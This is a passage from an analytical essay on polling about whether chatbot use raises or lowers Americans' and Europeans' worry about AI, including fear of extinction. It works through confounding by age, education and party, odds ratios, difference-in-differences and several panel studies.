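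| Poll | Users expecting a negative effect | Comparison group expecting a negative effect | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | 17% | 50% | −33 points |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 27% | about 56% (calculated from the national figure) | −29 points |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 34% | 46% | −12 points |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 29% | 54% | −25 points |

Users were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users thought its effect would be positive. In March, weekly users trusted AI more than other people did in every respect YouGov asked about. 82% trusted it at least a fair amount to be accurate, compared with 35% of other people, and 55% trusted it to make ethical decisions, compared with 11%.

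The opt-in polls may exaggerate how enthusiastic users are. Only 23% and 29% of Annenberg's heavy users expected a positive effect, about half the share among YouGov's weekly users. Annenberg offered "equal" as an answer and asked about the next ten years, which probably explains part of the difference. Careless respondents ticking favourable answers in the opt-in polls could explain some of the rest. Users in another probability sample were also lukewarm. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of these, 28% expected the effect on people's daily lives to be more positive than negative, 20% expected the reverse and 32% expected an equal mixture. The survey included only users, so it can't show how they differ from non-users, but its results cast doubt on the idea that people who use chatbots are won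 over.

Heavy users were more hopeful than non-users about some effects of AI and about as pessimistic about others. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 68% and 69% expected it to be bad for personal privacy. But only 14% of non-users thought AI would be good for education, compared with 44% of heavy users, while 49% of non-users and 31% of heavy users thought it would be bad. In the spring, 31% of non-users and 72% of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, while 27% and 10% expected it to be bad.

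The usual argument for worrying about catastrophe begins with the belief that AI will become very capable, and weekly users were more likely than other Americans to hold that belief. In March 2025, 56% of weekly users thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, compared with 43% of other Americans. Nearly equal shares (14% and 13%) thought it already was. Among the chatbot users in Elon's survey, 53% expected the models to surpass human intelligence in most important ways within a decade and 40% expected them to develop their own identity and goals, but 55% expected people to keep control of them. A user could hold all these beliefs and think extinction either likely or unlikely.

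Trust and worry can also rise together. In a July survey by YouGov, 82% of avid AI users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users, yet avid users were slightly more concerned about its accuracy (63% against 59%). People who rely on a tool every day have more reason to care about its mistakes. In Quinnipiac's survey, respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their own lives (40% against 22%).

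So these surveys don't show whether users are still more worried about extinction than non-users. The April 2023 poll found that they were, but it is no longer recent, and the hopeful answers of 2025 and 2026 express general optimism about AI rather than views on extinction.

In YouGov's two 2025 polls, the share of weekly AI users who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose by 10 points between March and June. Among everyone else, it rose by about 6 points. The rise in both groups suggests that some of the cause lay outside people's own use of AI, perhaps in the news or the job market.

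### Following a group whose members change

A 2023 Pew finding looks like evidence that contact with AI made people worry. *Pew Research* (Lucariello, 2023), an article about the survey in the magazine Campus Technology, reports that among Americans who said they had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% in August 2023. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the start of that period.

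The group of people who had heard a lot about AI changed between December and August, because newcomers joined as public awareness grew. Someone who was already worried in December but had heard only a little, and then read a lot about AI in the spring, would add to the group's concern without having changed her mind.

To see how much newcomers could have contributed to the rise, suppose the group grew from 25 in every 100 Americans to 35. About 8 of the original 25 were concerned (31%), compared with between 16 and 17 of the later 35 (47%). If none of the original members had changed their minds, almost 9 of the 10 newcomers must have been concerned. In the country as a whole, 52% of people were concerned in August. If the newcomers resembled the country, concern among the original members must have risen to about 45%. New members therefore probably account for only part of the rise, unless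 the group grew much more than this or its newcomers were unusually worried.

A better reason for caution is that concern rose at least as much among people who had heard less about AI. By Lucariello's figures, it rose 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had not heard much. Both groups could have become more concerned without anyone changing their mind, if the people who switched groups were more concerned than the group they joined but less concerned than the group they left. But switching groups cannot raise the national figure, which went from 38% to 52%, so many Americans did become more concerned.

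In Morning Consult's April 2023 poll, half of weekly AI users had heard a lot about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to do any task a human can, compared with 7% of non-users. Users and non-users that month therefore also differed in how much they had heard about the idea behind the extinction warnings. If users were more worried, either that idea or the chatbots could have been the cause.

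People also move between the user and non-user groups, sometimes quickly. Most respondents to Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, 1,241 people, took part in both. The number of non-users still rose from 195 to 253 in about four months, because people were classified by whether they had used AI in the past month. Over the same period, the share of non-users who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of all adults who did so fell slightly, from 42% to 39%. But some of the summer's non-users had been users in the spring. Fewer non-users were also unsure in the summer, and among those with an opinion, the negative share rose only from 60% to 64%. The increase therefore doesn't show that people who stay away from AI became much more hostile to it.

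### Why countries are no substitute for people

Good comparisons of individuals are scarce, but comparisons of countries can mislead. Even if people in high-use countries worried less about AI, it wouldn't follow that use reassures people, as two invented countries show.

| | Share who use chatbots | Users who are worried | Non-users who are worried | Everyone who is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
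| Country A | 80% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Country B | 40% | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Country A has twice as many users as Country B and about half as much worry, yet in both countries users are 10 points more worried than non-users. The national totals make it look as if users worry less because something else, such as newspapers, the economy or distrust of government, makes everyone in Country B more anxious. The mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group totals is known as the ecological fallacy.

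Britain and the United States are about as fair a comparison as international polling offers, but even their results show little about whether using AI makes people worry. In separate polls on 4 December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults and 77% of American adults were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Americans were more likely to be very concerned (39% against 29%), while slightly more Britons had not used AI in the past year (37% against 30%). These national figures don't show whether the worried people in each country were the ones using AI. Someone could therefore use them to argue that AI use makes people afraid, because strong concern was more common in the country with more use, or that it makes no difference, because overall concern was almost equal.

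National totals can mislead within one country too. In the British poll, more people had lost trust in AI over the past year (24%) than had gained it (20%), while use was growing. YouGov's article on the poll concludes from this that exposure to AI has not built trust. But the totals could be the same if users had come to trust AI more and non-users had come to trust it less. To check, YouGov would need to report the two groups separately.

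## Adjusting for age, education, sex and party

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were 26 percentage points more likely to be concerned about extinction than people who never used them. Frequent users also tend to be younger, better educated and male, so those differences could explain some or all of the gap.

Weighting doesn't remove the age difference between users and non-users. YouGov weights its sample to contain the right share of young people overall, but users in the weighted sample are still younger than non-users, because the same is true in the country as a whole.

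### How adjustment works

To adjust for age, an analyst splits the sample into age groups. Within each group she subtracts the share of non-users who are worried from the share of users who are worried. She then averages these differences, giving each group as much weight as it has in the adult population:

adjusted gap = Σ *w*ₐ × (*u*ₐ − *n*ₐ)

Here *a* stands for an age group, *w*ₐ for its share of all adults, and *u*ₐ and *n*ₐ for the shares of its users and non-users who are worried. The Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose 20% of adults are under 30, 58% are between 30 and 64, and 22% are older, and the gaps in those groups are 10, 15 and 5 points. The adjusted gap is 0.20 × 10 + 0.58 × 15 + 0.22 × 5, or about 12 points.

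This works well only if every group has plenty of users and non-users. Of the 487 people aged 65 and over in Morning Consult's April 2023 poll, only 19 used AI at least weekly. A percentage based on 19 people can easily be off by 20 points, yet the formula would give that age group more than a fifth of the total weight. Splitting by more traits makes the problem worse. Three age groups, three levels of education, two sexes and three party groups make 54 combinations, with an average of fewer than seven of the poll's 355 weekly users in each.

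Researchers therefore usually adjust for several traits at once with a regression. A standard regression makes the extra assumption that the link between use and worry is equally strong in every group, unless the researcher allows it to vary. If chatbots alarmed young people and reassured old ones, the result would be an average that described neither group.

### Age and extinction concern

In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Its article on the poll doesn't give separate figures for users and non-users in each age group, so an analyst can't apply the formula above. But if she knows the ages of users and non-users, she can estimate how large a gap age alone would produce.

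In YouGov's June 2023 survey, 34% of adults under 30 used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 6% of those 65 and over. 26% of the younger group and 61% of the older group never used them. Multiplying the rates for each age group by the number of people interviewed in that group gives the approximate age mixes in this table. The last column shows Pew's measure of general concern from that summer.

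| Age | Share of weekly users | Share of never-users | Extinction concern, April 2023 | General concern, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 38% | 12% | 60% | 42% |
| 30 to 64 | 55% | 56% | about 47% | about 53% |
| 65 and over | 7% | 31% | 30% | 61% |

The 47% is an estimate, chosen to fit the national figure of 46%, and the 53% combines two of Pew's age groups. If only age affected concern about extinction, the share of weekly users who were concerned would be 0.38 × 60 + 0.55 × 47 + 0.07 × 30, or about 51%. The same calculation gives about 43% for never-users, so age alone would produce a gap of 7 or 8 points.

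Splitting the middle group makes the estimate larger. Among people aged 30 to 44, 30% used AI tools weekly, compared with 11% of those aged 45 to 64. If concern declined steadily with age, with 54% of the younger half and 42% of the older half concerned, the gap due to age would be about 10 points. Both estimates are slightly too high if use raises worry, because some of the extra concern among young people would then result from their heavier use.

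Age therefore probably explains between a quarter and two-fifths of the 26-point gap, leaving 16 to 19 points.

For general concern, age works in the opposite direction. The same calculation with Pew's figures gives 49% of users and 54% of never-users as concerned, so age alone would make users look about 5 points less concerned. Adjusting for age would therefore shrink the gap in fear of extinction and push the gap in general concern towards more concern among users. This is another reason not to treat general concern as a stand-in for fear of extinction.

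### A poll in which age made no difference

Morning Consult, which interviewed its respondents a few days before YouGov's second poll, found a very different pattern when it asked how concerned people were about AI posing "an existential threat to humans". Among adults under 35, 63% were very or somewhat concerned, as were 64% of those 65 and over. Age would therefore produce no gap between users and non-users on this question, even though only 5% of weekly users were 65 or over, compared with 29% of non-users.

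The wording may explain some of the disagreement. Politicians and journalists use "existential threat" loosely, and an older person who thinks AI is dangerous could agree that it is one without picturing human extinction. The oldest group was the most likely to be very concerned (41%, against 32% of those under 35). But YouGov's pattern has some support from elsewhere. In April, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that older respondents were less inclined to think AI was at all likely to cause extinction, and much more sceptical that it would ever become more intelligent than people.

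The raw gap was also smaller in Morning Consult's poll, at 10 points instead of 26. In that poll, 70% of weekly users and 60% of non-users were concerned about an existential threat. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that the non-users included some people who had tried ChatGPT and stopped.

Much of the 10-point gap arose because 17% of non-users answered "don't know", compared with 5% of weekly users. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% of weekly users and 72% of non-users were concerned, a difference that chance could easily produce.

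### How the age pattern changed

A correction for age has to use figures from the same period as the gap it corrects. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives general concern by age for every year since 2021, and Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) does the same for ChatGPT use since 2023. The last column of this table combines them to estimate the gap in general concern between ChatGPT users and non-users that age alone would produce.

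| Year | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap due to age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | −5 points |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | −5 points |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | −2 points |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | −1 point |

The estimates assume that the four age groups make up about 20%, 33%, 25% and 22% of adults. With those shares, Pew's age figures for ChatGPT use reproduce its national figures to within one percentage point. Estimates are needed because Pew asked about ChatGPT use and concern about AI in different surveys. In 2023, for example, it asked 5,057 adults about ChatGPT in July and 11,201 adults about general concern shortly afterwards, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*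 (2023).

In 2023 the youngest adults were the least concerned group by a clear margin. By 2026 their figure had risen to 55%, higher than that of people aged 50 to 64. Users had also become older, as ChatGPT spread to 37% of that age group and 19% of those 65 and over. The bias due to age had therefore almost disappeared, and reusing the 2023 correction would overcorrect by about 4 points. These figures don't show whether the age pattern for extinction concern also changed.

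Among under-30s, concern rose as the share who used ChatGPT grew from 33% to 61% over the same three years. Use grew even more among people aged 30 to 49, from 21% to 55%, but their general concern rose by only 3 points. Among those aged 50 to 64, use rose by 24 points and concern fell by 12. These group totals don't suggest a simple link between use and concern in either direction, and they can't show what happened to individual users.

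### Education, sex and party

Morning Consult's tables allow the same calculation for the other three traits, using the same question about an existential threat. A plus sign in the last column means that the trait made weekly users look more worried than non-users.

| Trait | Weekly users and non-users | Share concerned | Gap due to this trait alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5% and 29% were 65 or over | 64% at 65 or over; 63% under 35 | 0 |
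| Education | 31% and 8% had a postgraduate degree | 70% with a postgraduate degree; 64% with a bachelor's degree only; 61% with neither | +2 points |
| Sex | 71% and 40% were men | 64% of men; 61% of women | +1 point |
| Party | 63% and 36% were Democrats | 66% of Democrats; 64% of Republicans; 57% of independents | +2 points |

Added together, the separate effects of the four traits account for about half of the 10-point gap. This total is only approximate because the traits overlap. Half of weekly users in the poll were Democratic men, compared with 12% of non-users, and Democratic men were also the most worried of the six combinations of sex and party, at 69%. Sex and party combined produce a gap of about 3 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. Other overlaps, such as between education and party, could lower the total.

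Education had the largest effect in this poll because use differed so much between education groups. Among postgraduates, 39% used AI weekly, compared with 11% of people without a bachelor's degree. Use still differed by education in 2025, when Pew Research Center found that 52% of postgraduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of people with a high school education or less. But education also affects what people hear about AI. In a March 2023 Pew survey described in Search Engine Journal's *Americans Know About ChatGPT But Few Use It, Survey Finds*, about 80% of postgraduates had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Adjusting for education therefore also removes some of the influence of the news, which helps isolate the effect of using a chatbot.

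The effect of sex depends on how the analyst treats people who have no opinion. In Morning Consult's poll, 17% of women and 9% of men said they didn't know whether they were concerned about an existential threat. Without them, women were slightly more worried than men (74% against 71%). Since most weekly users were men, the sex difference would then make users look a little less worried instead of a little more. Women's answers were also mixed in the Rethink Priorities poll, where they were more sceptical than men that AI would outstrip human intelligence but more in favour of pausing its development.

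The gap between the parties seems to change direction from poll to poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey of May 2023, according to BusinessWorld, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. A month earlier, Morning Consult had found the two groups nearly equal, at 65% and 64%. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov found Democrats more concerned than Republicans about the end of the human race, by 46% to 37%. But that question asked about "a technology", so some respondents may have been thinking about weapons or engineered viruses.

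Party differences on AI seem to depend partly on who is in the White House. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. In 2026, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in AI companies (65% against 53%), although the parties had not differed on this in 2024. Fear of extinction may not change in the same way, but reusing a party correction from 2023 is no safer than reusing an age correction.

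Party could have had only a small effect on the gap. In YouGov's June 2023 survey, 52% of Trump voters and 39% of Biden voters never used AI tools, while the two groups were about equally likely to use them weekly. Among people who had voted for either man, Trump voters therefore made up about 54% of never-users and 46% of weekly users. If Trump voters were 10 points more worried than Biden voters, as Reuters and Ipsos found, party would make weekly users look about 1 point less worried than never-users.

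Party matters more when poll respondents have to pick the likeliest cause of extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI, apparently because so many Democrats picked climate change. Researchers comparing users and non-users on that question would need to adjust for party even if Republicans and Democrats had the same views on AI.

### Studies that adjust for several traits at once

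The most useful published regression comes from Britain. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, and about 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks of AI chatbots. The researchers compared regular users (those who used chatbots at least weekly) with everyone else, holding constant age, sex, political orientation and whether they had a degree.

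The adjusted result is an odds ratio of 0.35. The odds of being worried are the share of people who are worried divided by the share who aren't, so if 80% of a group are worried, the odds are 4. A ratio of 0.35 means that the odds for regular users were about a third of the odds for everyone else, not that regular users were a third as likely to be worried. Given that about 68% of the sample were regular users, the ratio corresponds to roughly 63% of regular users being worried and 83% of other people. After adjustment, then, the share who were worried was about 20 points lower among regular users, and the study's range of uncertainty for the odds ratio (0.27 to 0.45) implies a gap of roughly 16 to 24 points.

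| Trait | Odds ratio for worry about chatbots' risks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| Ten more years of age | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Being male | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Having a degree | 1.17 | 0.95 to 1.44 |
| Ten points further right on a 100-point scale | 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Chatbot use was far more strongly linked to worry than any of the other traits were. Regular users also scored about 19 points higher on a 100-point scale from more harms than benefits to more benefits than harms, while men scored about 7 points higher than other respondents. Older people were less worried about chatbots' risks than younger people with similar habits and politics, whereas Pew found the reverse for general concern in the United States in 2023. Having a degree made no clear difference.

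The 20-point gap is good evidence that age, sex, education and politics don't fully explain the hopefulness of chatbot users. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone worried about the "potential risks of AI chatbots" may be thinking of false medical advice or lonely teenagers. The study also doesn't compare users with people who have never used a chatbot. Some 93% of the sample had used one, so most of the comparison group were occasional users. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where volunteers are paid to take part in research, and 59% had a degree.

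Another British study found an even larger difference, but on the narrower subject of job security. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,061 people in March 2025. In the survey, 49% of non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 18% of frequent users. Older people and women were more likely to see a threat, and having a degree made no apparent difference. Florian Stoeckel, who led the research, said that whether people used the technology was the factor most strongly linked to their views. The university's announcement gives no regression coefficients, so it is unclear how large the raw 31-point gap would be after adjustment.

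A follow-up by the same team covered more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports very similar divides in all eight, so the pattern isn't limited to Britain. But the questions in this study were also about job security, not catastrophe.

### Why controlling for trust or knowledge can hide an effect

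Adjusting for age and sex improves the estimate of how chatbots affect worry, since chatbots can't change either trait, but adjusting for attitudes that chatbots might change, such as trust in AI, can make the estimate much worse.

Suppose that 80% of users and 40% of non-users trust AI, and that 30% of people who trust it worry about catastrophe, compared with 60% of those who don't. Overall, 36% of users and 48% of non-users are worried, a gap of 12 points. If the analyst compares only people with the same level of trust, the gap disappears. The same survey figures could arise in two ways. If people who already trusted AI were more inclined to try chatbots, then use had no effect on worry and the analyst was right to adjust. If using chatbots made people trust AI, then use lowered worry by 12 points and the adjustment removed that effect.

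Trust could pose this problem. In their British survey, Enock and Margetts found that the odds of trusting information from chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high for regular users as for everyone else, depending on the topic. They left trust out of their regression on worry, which was sensible because including it could have hidden part of any effect of use.

Knowledge raises the same difficulty, as Morning Consult's tables show. The pollster counted people as aware if they had heard at least some about artificial general intelligence or about the "singularity", the point at which such AI exceeds human intelligence. 93% of weekly users were aware, compared with 49% of non-users. Among aware people, 71% were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 50% of everyone else. This difference in awareness alone would produce a 9-point gap in concern between weekly users and non-users.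 The actual gap was 10 points, so adjusting for awareness would remove almost all of it.

A single survey can't show whether people became aware of AI before or after they tried ChatGPT. People who already followed the news about AI may have been both more worried and more likely to try ChatGPT, and using it may have made no difference. Others may have tried ChatGPT, been astonished by it, and then started reading about where AI was heading. For them, awareness is part of how the chatbot made them worry.

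The same caution applies to leaving out people who answered "don't know", which nearly eliminated the gap in Morning Consult's poll. If using a chatbot leads people to form an opinion, and most of those opinions are worried ones, then chatbot use has increased the number of worried people, and leaving out the undecided hides that increase.

Controlling for knowledge can also create a gap in worry between users and non-users where there is none. People may learn about AI because they use it or because it worries them. In that case, many non-users who know a lot about AI will have learned about it out of worry. Among knowledgeable people, users would then be less worried than non-users even if using a chatbot had no effect.

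### How strong a missing trait would have to be

Surveys leave out many traits that could matter, such as curiosity about technology or a taste for science fiction. Someone who wants to blame one of them for the whole gap can at least work out how powerful it would need to be. The gap that a trait produces is approximately

(share of users with the trait − share of non-users with it) × (difference in worry between people with and without it).

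Age probably left 16 to 19 points of YouGov's gap unexplained. If education, sex and party had the same influence there as in Morning Consult's poll, they would remove up to 5 more points, leaving 11 to 19. To produce a 15-point gap, another trait would have to be something like 50 points more common among frequent users than among never-users of the same age, education, sex and party, and people with the trait would have to be 30 points more likely to worry. Both differences have to be large because the gap they produce is one multiplied by the other.

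Few traits are that strongly linked to seeing AI as a threat. In the Exeter study, 58% of people who identified as working class saw AI as a threat, compared with 33% of those who identified as middle class. Even if every non-user had been working class and every frequent user middle class, class would have accounted for only 25 points of the 31-point gap between non-users and frequent users.

However, adjusting only for these four traits would miss some surprisingly large differences between users and non-users. In Morning Consult's poll, 31% of weekly users belonged to non-Christian religions, compared with 5% of non-users. Nothing about chatbots seems likely to explain this difference, which may be due to an unusual online sample or careless answers. Since 72% of respondents in non-Christian religions were concerned about an existential threat, compared with 62% of everyone else, religion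 alone would produce a gap in concern of nearly 3 points between users and non-users, more than age, education, sex or party did separately.

Awareness of artificial general intelligence could account for even more of the gap in worry, about 9 points. It was 44 points more common among weekly users, and aware people were 21 points more likely to be worried (0.44 × 21 ≈ 9). If people became aware through the news before they ever tried a chatbot, and if awareness mattered as much in YouGov's poll, adjusting for it would cut a remaining gap of 15 points to about 6. The margin of error on YouGov's gap is about 10 points.

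## Telling whether use changed worry or worry changed use

No adjustment to YouGov's gap can show whether using AI tools made people worry or worried people took up the tools. Two people of the same age and education may have differed in how worried they were to begin with.

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses Pew data to relate use of generative AI to views of AI's impact. The paper controls for age, sex, race, education, income, region, ideology and whether people live in a metropolitan area, but it still presents the result as non-causal.

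### How worry could affect use

Worry could discourage chatbot use or encourage it. *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students’ AI literacy* notes that anxiety about AI may stop people using it, but that anxious people who know something about the technology may use it more, to reduce their uncertainty. Either tendency alone can produce a large gap in worry between users and non-users. In this invented example, 400 of 1,000 people are worried before any of them has used a chatbot, and using one changes nobody's mind.

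| | Worried people who start | Unworried people who start | Users who are worried | Non-users who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry puts people off | 120 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 120 of 420 (29%) | 280 of 580 (48%) |
| Worry makes people curious | 200 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 200 of 380 (53%) | 200 of 620 (32%) |

Users end up about 20 points less worried than non-users in the top row and about 20 points more worried in the bottom row. If the same pattern holds among young and old, and in both parties, adjusting for age and party won't change the gap.

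But curiosity is a weak explanation for YouGov's 26-point gap. If the poll included about 200 frequent users and 420 never-users, worried people would need to have been twice as likely as the rest to end up as frequent users instead of never-users. Curiosity is a better reason to try ChatGPT once than to keep using it. Anyone alarmed by the open letter also had less than three weeks to become a frequent user before YouGov finished interviewing. The explanation better fits people who had worried about AI for years, but there can't have been many of them.

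*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found that people who had used AI for six years or more scored higher on "cybernetic revolt fear", which concerns losing control of AI, than people who had used it for a year or less. This is one of the few published links between AI use and worry about something close to catastrophe. But anyone with six years' experience started before ChatGPT existed, and people who sought out AI that early may already have thought it powerful and dangerous.

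### Why non-users stay away

Researchers can ask people whether worry keeps them away from chatbots. Pew did so in a survey of 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, reported in *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half never used chatbots, and Pew asked them about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
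|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others might judge them | 3% | 11% |

The five reasons did not include fear of catastrophe. Someone who avoids chatbots because she thinks AI might kill everyone could only have said that she was uninterested or that none of the reasons applied, so the survey can't show how many such people there are. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, offers non-users twelve reasons in its questionnaire *AI Trends_Wave6*, including ethics, environmental harm and simply not liking AI. Fear of catastrophe isn't one of the twelve either, though respondents can write in another reason.

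The answers to Pew's survey are good evidence that everyday worries reduce use. Among non-users, 54% (about 28% of all American adults) said privacy was a major reason they didn't use chatbots. People don't always know why they avoid something, but at least some of these people would very likely have tried a chatbot otherwise. Sceptics staying away must therefore explain at least part of chatbot users' hopefulness in the United States, and probably in Britain too.

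It is less clear that fear of extinction would have the same effect. A person who worries about her privacy can protect it by not typing her secrets into ChatGPT, but refusing to use ChatGPT does almost nothing to protect her from a future AI that nobody can control. She might still refuse on principle.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

A panel study can measure people's worry before any of them have used a chatbot and again after some have started, as in this invented example.

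| | Worried at first interview | Worried at second interview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start using a chatbot | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| People who never use one | 35% | 40% | +5 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 18 points | +3 points |

A single poll at the time of the second interview would find a gap of 18 points. Fifteen of those points were there before anyone had used a chatbot, so use can't have caused them. Worry also rose by 5 points among people who never started, perhaps because of the news. If the new users would have changed by the same 5 points anyway, using a chatbot added 3. In general,

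effect of use = (change among people who start) − (change among people who never do).

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can begin with different levels of worry, but the method assumes that without chatbots their worry would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if new users also read more alarming news between the interviews, or if an alarming article led them to try a chatbot. Researchers can partly test the assumption by adding an earlier interview. If worry was already rising faster among the people who would later start using chatbots, the assumption is probably wrong.

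The calculation also requires everyone in the user group to have started after the first interview. The question and its answer options must stay the same, and the people who drop out must not differ in ways that distort the comparison. If frightened users are more likely to drop out, the remaining users will make the whole group look less worried than it is.

Small effects are hard to detect even when all this holds. Suppose the example involved 300 new users and 700 people who never started, and a fifth of each group changed their answer in either direction. The margin of error on the 3-point effect would be about 6 points.

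### Four studies that span the arrival of chatbots

Four research teams have repeated their questions as chatbots spread. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) studied Danes, and Dubèl and colleagues studied the Dutch. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the Swiss, and IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* followed Americans.

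| Study | People and dates | Same people each time? | Views measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaksen and colleagues | 5,899 adults in central Denmark, 2022 and 2024 | Yes | Whether AI in healthcare brings more benefit or more risk |
| Dubèl and colleagues | 1,212 Dutch adults in early 2023, falling to 750 by the autumn | Yes | How much ChatGPT will affect society, and whether for better or worse |
| IWM | 1,007 Americans in September 2024, falling to 514 by July 2025 | Yes | Trust in AI, fear of it and concern about it in general |
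| Baumann and colleagues | 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022, and 1,488 in summer 2023 | No | Whether AI should make seven kinds of decision |

None of the four included a question about extinction or any other catastrophe. They can still show how much users differed from non-users before using AI, and whether users' opinions of it changed afterward.

### A gap that was there before ChatGPT

The Danish study comes closest to the ideal design because nobody could have used ChatGPT when the first interviews took place. By 2024, 1,195 of the participants had used it and 4,704 had not. The table compares these two groups' answers in both years.

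| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later users who saw mainly benefits | 61.5% | 55.7% | −5.8 points |
| Non-users who saw mainly benefits | 35.1% | 29.3% | −5.8 points |
| Later users who saw mainly risks | 2.7% | 7.2% | +4.5 points |
| Non-users who saw mainly risks | 3.5% | 6.6% | +3.1 points |

Users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits in 2024, but the gap was already that large in 2022. A survey from 2024 alone would have made ChatGPT look like the cause. The share seeing mainly risks rose 1.4 points more among users than among non-users, a difference that could easily be chance.

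Isaksen and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to ChatGPT because they compare people who gave the same answer in 2022. Among those who were unsure then, 29% of people who later used ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had about three times the odds of making that change. Among people who already saw mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of later users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users.

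These results don't contradict the equal falls in the table, because later users were more likely to keep a favourable view, but far more of them had one to begin with.

Which comparison is closer to the truth depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT. Survey answers depend partly on chance. Someone who loves gadgets might tick "don't know" in 2022 because he was in a hurry, then give his usual favourable answer in 2024 whether or not he had used ChatGPT. If people like him were more common among later users than among non-users, comparing those who were unsure in 2022 would make ChatGPT look more persuasive than it was. The table could make it look less persuasive than it was, because so many users were favourable at the start that they might have lost more than 5.8 points if they had never tried ChatGPT.

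Using ChatGPT may also have helped unsure people make up their minds either way. In the unweighted sample, unsure people who used ChatGPT had higher odds of moving to "mainly risks", and also to "mainly benefits", than unsure non-users. After weighting the sample to resemble the region's population, the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in moves towards risk.

The participants were not typical chatbot users. Their average age was 65, about half had diabetes, and only 155 used ChatGPT often. Opinions about AI in hospitals are also very different from opinions about whether AI threatens human survival. Still, the study shows that a gap in a single survey can be misleading, even when it is large and the explanation seems obvious.

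### The Swiss study questioned different people

For the Swiss study, a survey company recruited a separate sample for each wave, and Baumann and colleagues compared the waves with a statistical test for two different samples. They collected the answers anonymously and report no matching of individuals. The paper's title calls it a "two-wave survey study", which readers could easily take to mean a panel, where the same people are surveyed each time.

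Swiss opposition to letting AI make decisions grew between the two survey waves. Averaged across seven decisions, such as granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. By the second wave, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, but the researchers had no earlier answers from those people and left ChatGPT use out of their regressions.

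University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. If Swiss graduates were also the most likely to try ChatGPT, as American graduates were, then opposition grew most in the groups that used it least. That would be weak evidence against the idea that trying ChatGPT turned people against AI, because it only compares groups.

The study provides no evidence about worry over catastrophe. In the survey's introduction, Baumann and colleagues asked respondents to think about AI already in use and its obvious further developments, not about "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence". Their example of such a system was Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

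The British paper *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) has no panel that follows the same people over time, so it pairs similar people from government surveys in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 4,000 respondents. Pairing makes the two samples easier to compare, but it can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

### News as a rival cause

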